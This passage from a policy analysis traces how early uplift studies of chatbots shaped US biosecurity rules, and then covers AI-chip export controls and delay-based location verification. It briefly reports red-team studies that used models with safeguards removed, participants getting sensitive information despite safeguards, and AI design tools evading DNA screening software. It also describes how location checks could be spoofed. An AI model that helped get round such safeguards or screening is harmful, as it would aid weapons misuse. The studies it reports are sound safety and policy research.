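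Two of the MIT authors also worked at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. In late October 2023 they and several colleagues posted a follow-up in which participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model, one with its safeguards removed. This study had no internet-only group. It appeared days before Biden signed the order, too late to have had much effect on the text.

### What Biden ordered, and where it came from

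The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, compared with 10^26 for other models. These biological models learn patterns in DNA or proteins much as a language model learns patterns in text. Scientists use them to predict what a protein does or to design a new one, but the models do not explain laboratory work to beginners.

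The chatbot exercises therefore provide almost no evidence about the 10^23 threshold, which the order applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Soice and colleagues did propose outside evaluations for all new language models larger than GPT-3, which took a similar amount of computation to train (about 3 × 10^23 operations), but they were writing about general chatbots. No known model had reached the order's general threshold, so the reporting duty did not cover any of the chatbots the MIT groups had used.

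Work on biological design tools is a more likely source of the separate category. In June 2023 Jonas Sandbrink of the University of Oxford argued that these tools pose a different risk from language models, because they could extend what skilled people can do, while chatbots mainly help the unskilled. The order cites no papers and does not explain the choice of 10^23. The grade for this provision is "sequence only".

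The biological threshold of 10^23 operations, unlike the general threshold, was below the training compute of at least one existing model. xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model published in July 2023, had 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the biological threshold. The drafters may have wanted to cover the largest existing models of this kind, or they may not have known that any exceeded the threshold.

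The red-teaming provision has a stronger link to the early evidence. Until government testing guidance was ready, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for "non-state actors". They also had to report tests on software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, had promised the White House to test for nearly the same dangers, listed in similar wording. The White House negotiated that promise with companies that were doing the testing and then issued the order. This justifies the grade "shared people", though it shows only that officials knew of the companies' work, not that a particular result persuaded them.

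RAND staff reportedly supplied drafts for the order's biosecurity provisions. At the time, RAND was running its own study of AI and biological attacks, and it published an interim report two weeks before Biden signed the order.

Biden's order also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of AI and biosecurity. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, asked how experts would evaluate the level of risk "with and without AI tools". Uplift studies make this comparison, but the order did not specify a method for it.

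The National Academies reported in March 2025 that existing biological AI tools could help design simpler things, such as individual molecules, but could not design a new virus from scratch. Weak early evidence was a good reason to commission such a study. But the order does not name any study that prompted this provision, so it also gets the grade "sequence only".

### DNA screening was a much older idea

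The executive order's other main biosecurity provision concerned companies that make custom DNA and RNA. In synthesis screening, the company compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks that the customer is legitimate. Biden gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a screening framework. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

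AI was part of the stated reason for screening. According to the order, AI could "substantially" increase the risk that people would misuse synthetic DNA. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) likewise presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI. Soice and colleagues had recommended universal screening ten months earlier, so their exercise could look like the source of the policy.

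The history makes that unlikely. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts in 2002, when scientists showed they could build a working virus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and proposed tying federal funding to the use of compliant suppliers. In response, the government convened a working group, which led to voluntary guidance in 2010. Officials began to review that guidance in 2018, published a draft revision in April 2022 and finished it in October 2023, the same month as the AI order. Soice and colleagues themselves wrote that the importance of universal screening had been "well-known since 2006".

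Political interest was also rising before the chatbot evidence existed. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, then 18 from 2022 onwards. Three of those 18 came in September and October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One was a letter from Representative Anna Eshoo urging the White House to address biosecurity risks from AI. She sponsored a screening bill in July 2023.

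The screening provision has a documented link to the older biosecurity work because Biden told OSTP to incorporate existing government guidance as appropriate. *Public Comment Response to RFI*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, also states that the framework built on longstanding voluntary commitments. The link to the chatbot exercises is rated "sequence only" because the evidence shows only the order of events.

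Still, concern about AI may have made a difference. The funding condition had been a proposal for 17 years, and the health department's revised guidance of October 2023 was still voluntary. The advice became a requirement only through an order about AI. Mehta and Hopkins explain the timing with a standard theory of policymaking, in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics have to coincide. On that account, AI made an old problem seem urgent when the solution was already written. This explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that chatbot research produced the rule or that AI had nothing to do with it.

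| Provision of the 2023 order | Closest earlier work | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 threshold for biological models | Papers on biological design tools | Sequence only |
| Reporting of red-team results on biological weapons | Company red-teaming | Shared people |
| Federal studies of AI and biological risk | Chatbot exercises and company red-teaming | Sequence only |
| Synthesis screening tied to funding | Biosecurity advice and guidance since 2006 | Documented link |
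| Synthesis screening tied to funding | Chatbot exercises | Sequence only |

### The controlled studies

The first two controlled studies came out in January 2024, three months after the order. Christopher Mouton and two colleagues at RAND had teams plan fictional biological attacks, with each person working up to 80 hours over seven weeks. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from the models.

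Neither result was very reassuring. RAND's study had only about a dozen main teams, too few to detect a modest effect. In OpenAI's study, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students. Both studies measured what people could write down, and both used models that are now long out of date.

Two larger studies followed in 2026.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
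|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (January 2024) | About 12 main teams of three | Internet only | Experts' rating of a written plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI (January 2024) | 50 biologists and 50 students | Internet only | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | Gains of 0.88 and 0.25, neither significant |
| Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 novices | Internet only | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
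| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 57 novices | Internet only | Accuracy on eight sets of computer-based tasks | Over 17% with models, about 5% without |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, or wet lab. The researchers registered the trial in advance and randomly assigned participants, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through harmless tasks that together represented the process of making a virus. The judges did not know which participants had used a model.

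Only 4 of the 77 people with models and 5 of the 76 without completed the three core tasks. The trial was designed for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, it would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures in the trial slightly favoured the models. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. These results are better evidence against a very large benefit in mid-2025 than against any benefit at all.

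The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that stood to benefit from reassuring results, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Registering the trial in advance also made it harder for anyone to choose a favourable outcome afterwards.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices answered biology questions or did coding tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with language models beat those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

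Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate", but the confidence interval they give is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success rather than the success rates. A rise from 5% to a little over 17% is still a large improvement, but it is closer to three and a half times the accuracy.

They also report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite safeguards. But in the detailed results, they describe these participants only as giving no indication of difficulty. This group would include anyone who never mentioned safeguards, so the figure does not show how often safeguards failed.

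### Why the two 2026 studies point different ways

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models do not explain the difference.

The tasks explain much of the difference between the computer-based and laboratory results. In a computer-based test, a model can supply the answer itself, and the participant only has to recognise and submit it. Models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In a laboratory, a beginner with a correct explanation must still handle equipment, notice when something looks wrong and repeat the work over several days. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what a written explanation cannot.

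Models also gave wrong answers that beginners could not easily spot. In the laboratory trial, they helped with step-by-step procedures but often made mistakes on a task that required analysing genetic sequences. A mistake can matter more in a long procedure than on a test, because an early one can ruin everything after it.

The participants may also have differed in their skill with language models. Some of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience evaluating them. Hong and colleagues gave their novices four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilled users might have learned more, although heavier users did not do noticeably better on the one task where the researchers could check.

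One exception to the benefit in the computer-based study was a long virology task, on which the group with models scored slightly lower. Both groups received the key scientific paper for this task, so models may have helped on other tasks mainly by helping people find the right information. The evidence is thin, because some models refused to help with the virology task and the researchers had accidentally left out part of its instructions.

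The two results are therefore compatible. Models in 2025 greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions but improved their laboratory work much less, if at all. Anyone who judges the danger from amateurs by question-and-answer scores will probably overestimate it.

### Evidence on newer models

No public wet-lab trial of novices appears to have used models released in 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the warning matters more as models improve.

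Regulators have to rely mainly on developers' own assessments of newer models, and these assessments can have serious consequences. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's internal trials found notable uplift from Claude 4 models on planning how to acquire biological weapons. This finding contributed to Anthropic's decision in 2025 to apply its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, the kind of commitment that responsible scaling policies contain. However, earlier trials of this type had only about eight to ten participants.

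Anthropic stated in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's assessment concerns skilled groups with money and equipment, so a trial of undergraduates cannot confirm or refute it. Almost all the public controlled evidence is about novices, even though Anthropic's most serious stated concern is now about experts.

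### From revocation to a missing framework

President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which ended its 10^23 reporting threshold for biological models. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act has a separate threshold for these models. The European Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models is unrelated to biology.

The screening framework outlasted the order by a few months. OSTP had released it in April 2024 and revised it that September. The funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. The news service Legis1 wrongly attributes this order to the Biden administration, which had ended more than three months earlier.

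Trump's order required a revised or replacement framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement. It also called for a strategy to extend screening beyond federally funded research. The advocacy group ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) welcomed the order's requirement for legislative proposals within 180 days, because OSTP cannot bind private buyers by itself. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* praised the screening provisions but called for incentives for companies to comply.

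Neither the framework nor the strategy had appeared when Epstein and colleagues published their review in June 2026. In July, according to Legis1, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether OSTP had finished the work. In early September, thirteen months after the deadline, the health department's preparedness agency still said on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that it would post the new framework once it was available.

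The delay has left researchers unsure which rules apply. Epstein and colleagues read Trump's order as rescinding the 2024 framework, which would leave the voluntary 2023 guidance in place, but some researchers told them they thought the framework had already replaced that guidance. The administration still says it wants screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that the White House plan of July 2025 repeats the funding condition and calls for enforcement instead of relying on suppliers' assurances.

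Enforcement depends on technical work that is unfinished. Screeners have to agree on which sequences are dangerous, and regulators need a way to test whether a supplier's software detects them. Biden had assigned the technical specifications to NIST and the stress tests to the Department of Homeland Security, but neither agency had produced them when Trump revoked the order. An international standard published in 2024 does cover screening, and according to Mehta and Hopkins, NIST's methods for measuring how well screening tools work now give encouraging results.

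Other researchers have shown why such tests matter. In a 2024 study, 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled disguised test orders, although the industry's consortium called the study misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from a reputable university. In October 2025, a team including Microsoft scientists reported that AI protein-design tools could produce sequences that some screening software missed. After a patch, the software caught all but 3% of them. The 2025 finding is much better evidence of a connection between AI and DNA screening than the 2023 classroom exercise, and it concerns the kind of model that the 10^23 threshold was meant to cover.

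Legislators have begun to act without the framework. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced a bill that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States to screen orders and customers. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by scientists, former White House officials and others, called for mandatory screening. The European Commission has proposed a similar duty for the EU, which is expected to be adopted in 2027. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024.

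### Can a rule be sound when its first evidence was weak?

How much evidence a rule needs depends on how burdensome it is and whether there are other reasons for it. Asking companies for test results they already have imposes little burden and produces better evidence. The classroom exercise and Anthropic's testimony were enough to justify that, and more than enough to justify commissioning studies. They would have been a poor basis for a more burdensome rule, such as a ban on a model. Soice and colleagues also proposed that developers remove the most dangerous publications from their training data, which they estimated at under 1% of those in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. This would have been far less burdensome than a ban, though they accepted that it would make models less useful for research in the affected fields.

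The 10^23 threshold is harder to defend because it had no stated reason, so nobody could tell what evidence would show that it was wrong. A developer of a harmless protein model could not argue that the model fell outside the threshold's purpose, and an official could not judge when to raise the threshold. A wrong number would have done limited harm, though, because the threshold required only reports and the Commerce Department could change it.

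The case for DNA screening is the strongest because it never depended on chatbots. Scientists had shown the underlying danger two decades before the order. Critics can still object that screening costs money and that existing oversight of laboratories is enough. Epstein and colleagues describe one school of thought that considers screening requirements largely performative. The laboratory trial did not test acquisition, the step that screening is meant to block, because Hong and colleagues supplied the materials. Its low success rates therefore don't support this view, even though most beginners failed with everything they needed.

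Justifying screening by reference to AI made it politically vulnerable to changes in AI policy. Mehta and Hopkins note that when Trump withdrew the AI order, he also put the standing of the screening framework in doubt, even though his administration supported screening. A statute such as the Cotton–Klobuchar bill would avoid that problem, because the duty to screen would no longer depend on a president's AI policy or on how much current chatbots help beginners.

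## Chip export controls and the demand for location verification

Since October 2022 the US government has tried to slow China's progress in advanced AI by controlling which chips companies may sell there. The Commerce Department defined the controls by chip specifications so that licensing officials could check products against them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, redesigned its products to fall just outside these limits. Smugglers took controlled chips to China through other countries. By 2025 legislators wanted a way to verify where exported chips were. Researchers had described methods for doing this but had tested them only on a small scale.

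### From a strategic aim to a chip specification

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to ship certain chips to China. The rule covered a chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and that also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing speed. BIS now calls that measure total processing performance, or TPP:

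TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. Most AI chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit operations, so multiplying by the bit length makes the two rates comparable. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's A100, the dominant AI chip of the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials therefore seem to have based both thresholds on this chip rather than on a research result. American export rules had used calculated performance scores for computers since the Cold War, so officials did not need AI research for the method either.

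Research on compute probably helped make AI chips a target. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, had worked in the White House until three months before the rule. That supports the grade "shared people" for the general idea, but it doesn't support a stronger grade for the numbers.

### Nvidia's redesigns

Within about a month, Nvidia had made a new chip for China, the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but cut its link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified its next flagship, the H100, in the same way to make the H800. Slower links delay training because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results, but good engineers can work around much of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

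In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Without the limit on performance density, a designer could have avoided the controls by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. The H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres. A quarter of it would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit, and a customer could buy four. But the new rule also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density (TPP divided by area) of at least 5.92, and each quarter would have the same density as the whole chip, about 19. Lower limits applied to a middle tier of data-centre chips, which included those with a TPP of 2,400 or more unless their density was very low.

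Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's score of 2,368 is 32 points, or a little over 1%, below the 2,400 threshold. A chip scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 still needed a density below 3.2, and the H20's is about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814).

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Treatment for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
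| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Outside the 2022 rule; covered from October 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Outside the 2022 rule; covered from October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Outside the 2023 rule; licence required from April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licences considered case by case since January 2026 |

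The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had faster memory than the H100. A model has to read its weights from memory again for each new token it generates, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running finished models, a distinction that neither TPP nor density captures. In April 2025, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed.

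Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia redesigned for China made up around 15% of its sales while they were legal to export, from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from about February 2024 to April 2025. BIS took roughly a year to close each gap in the rules, and a company can usually find the next gap faster than that because it controls every specification of its product.

The government then loosened the controls. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, a January 2026 BIS rule allows exports of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China on a case-by-case basis. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits just above the AMD chip's figures. BIS set these limits to allow exports of two existing chips, whereas it had set its first threshold to keep an existing chip out of China. Lau and colleagues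 report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

### Smuggling and the enforcement gap

Chinese buyers could also get banned chips illegally. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand needed no licence until November 2026, so the last transaction American officials could see was often legal.

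In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried (CNAS, 2023). Later evidence suggests this was about right or too low. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that over $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, that would be 20,000 to 33,000 chips in about three months. US prosecutors have also accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through an intermediary. In September 2026, C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported that restricted chips were still reaching China, some through universities and Southeast Asian ports (C4ADS, 2026).

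BIS has few staff to police this trade, and Transformer describes its resources as extremely constrained. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted. These devices can help build a case against a known suspect, but officials have to choose the shipments in advance.

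The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, shows how slow enforcement can be. Nvidia's general counsel put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Commerce agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department late that year. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, until 23 November 2026. Nobody in the dispute could look up the chips' location to settle whether they had been smuggled.

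### How a delay-based location check works

The obvious answer, satellite positioning, suits AI chips badly. Data centres block the signal, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites researchers who built a device to fake it for about $200. Internet addresses and nearby phone masts are also easy to fake. IAPS instead recommends timing how long a chip takes to answer a message, which works as follows:

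1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A landmark server, meaning a computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that the answer came from that chip, and the new number shows that nobody recorded the answer earlier.
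5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion depends on the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so

greatest distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose an exporter reports that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in that city receives a valid answer from the chip after 6 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 km away. The nearest point on China's Hainan island is almost 1,900 km away, so the chip is not in China. But it might be in Singapore, which is about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur.

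If smugglers take the chip to Shenzhen, some 2,500 km from the server, its answer will take at least 25 milliseconds to arrive through fibre. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence that a chip is not in a forbidden location. A slow answer is only a reason to investigate, because a delay of 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one still in Kuala Lumpur on a bad connection.

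Slow responses are common because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. Congestion and routing can make delays much worse. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the round trip between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. A delay of 356 milliseconds shows only that a chip is within 35,600 km, so it could be anywhere on Earth.

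Signals travel faster through air or space than through fibre, at about 300,000 km per second. A regulator worried about smugglers with radio or satellite links could therefore assume that a chip could be up to 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. In Kuala Lumpur, it would have to reject any answer that took longer than about 12 milliseconds. IAPS tried this stricter calculation on real connections and found that it might wrongly fail more than half of the chips. More servers close to the data centres would reduce such errors. IAPS thinks several servers per continent would be enough in most regions, but that East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each large city because they are close to China and Russia.

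### What the check cannot establish

A cheat can easily add delay, but this only enlarges the circle in which the chip might be. Added delay can, however, defeat a system that tries to calculate a chip's exact position from several servers. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which attackers shifted an apparent position by up to 1,000 km and escaped detection 74% of the time, and a study in which attackers who controlled a third of the servers shifted the position by about 700 km. These results are a reason to check only whether a chip is outside China, rather than exactly where it is.

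The most serious weakness is that somebody could extract the secret key from a chip. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen, and the response time would be consistent with the chip being in Malaysia. IAPS acknowledges that every mechanism of this kind assumes the key stays secret, and it leaves much of the problem of protecting the key to later research.

The owner can also disconnect the chip. The server then receives no response, just as it would if the chip had broken or been retired. A location check also cannot show what a chip is computing or for whom, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet.

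### Inspections, declarations and timing compared

CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* compares the available methods on four criteria: whether outsiders can verify the result, how accurate the result is, how well the method resists cheating, and how often a regulator can repeat it.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company declaration | Who takes responsibility for a chip's stated location | A smuggler can lie |
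| Physical inspection | Whether particular chips are in the building | Slow, labour-intensive and easy to evade with warning |
| Video or mail-in inspection | Whether the owner can show or produce a chip | The owner controls what the inspector sees |
| Satellite positioning | Position to within metres, if nobody interferes | Easy to fake and unreliable indoors |
| Checks between neighbouring machines | Whether machines sold together are still together | A smuggler can move the whole group |
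| Timed messages | Whether a chip is within a certain distance | Imprecise, and dependent on a secret key and a connection |

The method of checking between neighbours comes from *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, a survey in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. The survey also found that no single method suits every chip and customer. CSET prefers a central system of timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up the leads it produces. Combining them makes sense because the two methods fail in different ways. Inspectors could not visit every rack in the world, but they can check whether a chip with a suspicious delay is in its rack.

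CSET concludes that such a system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that its shortcomings have received too little attention. IAPS was more optimistic in an earlier paper, estimating that a purely software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But Transformer reports another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. This is hard to reconcile with the first figure unless the system mostly uses existing cloud servers. A demonstration on H100 chips did use rented Google servers.

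Even $12.5 million is little more than 1% of the value of the chips reportedly smuggled in three months of 2025. The estimate excludes the staff needed to follow up failed checks, who may cost more. If 1% of a million chips failed the check in a month for innocent reasons, BIS would have 10,000 leads to sort through.

CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer that ran its own checks would have to report evidence that might lose it a customer. CSET further recommends that one body remain responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands.

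### Mechanisms that could switch a chip off

Location checks are the mildest of the proposals known as hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions in a chip or its firmware that help enforce rules on the chip's use or check compliance with them. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out many of these mechanisms in a 2024 CNAS report. Under a licensing scheme, for example, a chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid digital permit, which would expire after a certain time or amount of computation. The regulator or manufacturer would not renew a missing chip's permit, so a smuggled chip would soon become useless.

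Other designs would slow the links between chips unless the owner had approval for a large cluster, or disable a chip outside its permitted region. IAPS points out that printer makers already region-lock ink cartridges. But a cartridge lock only has to stop ordinary customers, while a chip mechanism may have to withstand a government laboratory that can take the chip apart.

Aarne and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of opponent, as does IAPS. An American technology company has much to lose from being caught and will spend little on cheating. A shell company will spend more but still wants to stay hidden. A hostile state may spend a great deal and not care who finds out. IAPS judges that imperfect location checks should deter American technology companies and probably shell companies, but would only raise costs for hostile states and catch their occasional mistakes.

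Licensing is much less mature than location checks. It has the same requirements, including a key that nobody can extract, and it must also keep working when an attacker blocks its messages or resets its clock. Errors also do more harm, because a failed licence renewal could shut down an honest customer's data centre, while a failed location check leads to an enquiry. Anyone who stole the signing key might be able to shut down many customers' data centres at once.

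Nvidia objects to such mechanisms in principle, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill to require location checks expressly does not require a kill switch or a "geofencing mechanism" that would disable chips outside a set area. That is a fair description of the bill's text, but location checks and licensing rely on some of the same technology, so a foreign buyer might reasonably wonder whether a later law would require more.

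### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export, possibly including regular check-ins with a server, and would make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Two months later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House also called on the government to explore location verification.

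Critics said the technology was not ready. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, called the bill "not currently a viable solution" and thought it might do more harm than good. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress for a full technical review before any mandate. Critics also feared that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei if American chips came with tracking. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* countered that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, and that even an insecure check would give BIS early signs of suspicious activity.

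The fear about customers soon had some support. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches. A delay-based check needs neither, but the episode showed that a proposal in Congress could damage trust in a chip that did not yet have location verification.

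The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. The changes gave industry more time, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). This critical reading is by a blogger who says she has no legal experience, but it quotes the text at length.

| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms required | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
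| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce's power over stronger mechanisms | Must require suitable ones | May require them, within two further years |

The revised bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of mechanism, including "periodic" inspection of the customer's site. Rehman argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice, because otherwise the customer can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The bill would allow surprise visits but not require them.

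The bill makes the legal duty depend on the state of research at enactment. Commerce must require checks that are reliable as far as practicable, using "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". If officials decided that timed messages were not feasible on that date, they could accept inspections instead. Industry therefore had a reason to call the technology unproven. In the month of the committee vote, the Semiconductor Industry Association described the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

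Nvidia, a member of that association, had apparently taken a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could "of course" do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. He also has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, but Nvidia's products support his account.

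### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory for some customers

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers could use to monitor large numbers of chips. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, the principle IAPS had described. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* notes that Nvidia markets the software mainly for checking the health of chips, and that the company had "pushed back hard" against earlier proposals to put tracking in its hardware.

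Pressure on Nvidia grew sharply in the autumn of 2026. In October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China has denied the allegation, and Huang says he did not believe she was an asset. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later after President Trump lobbied it.

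On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The software will verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

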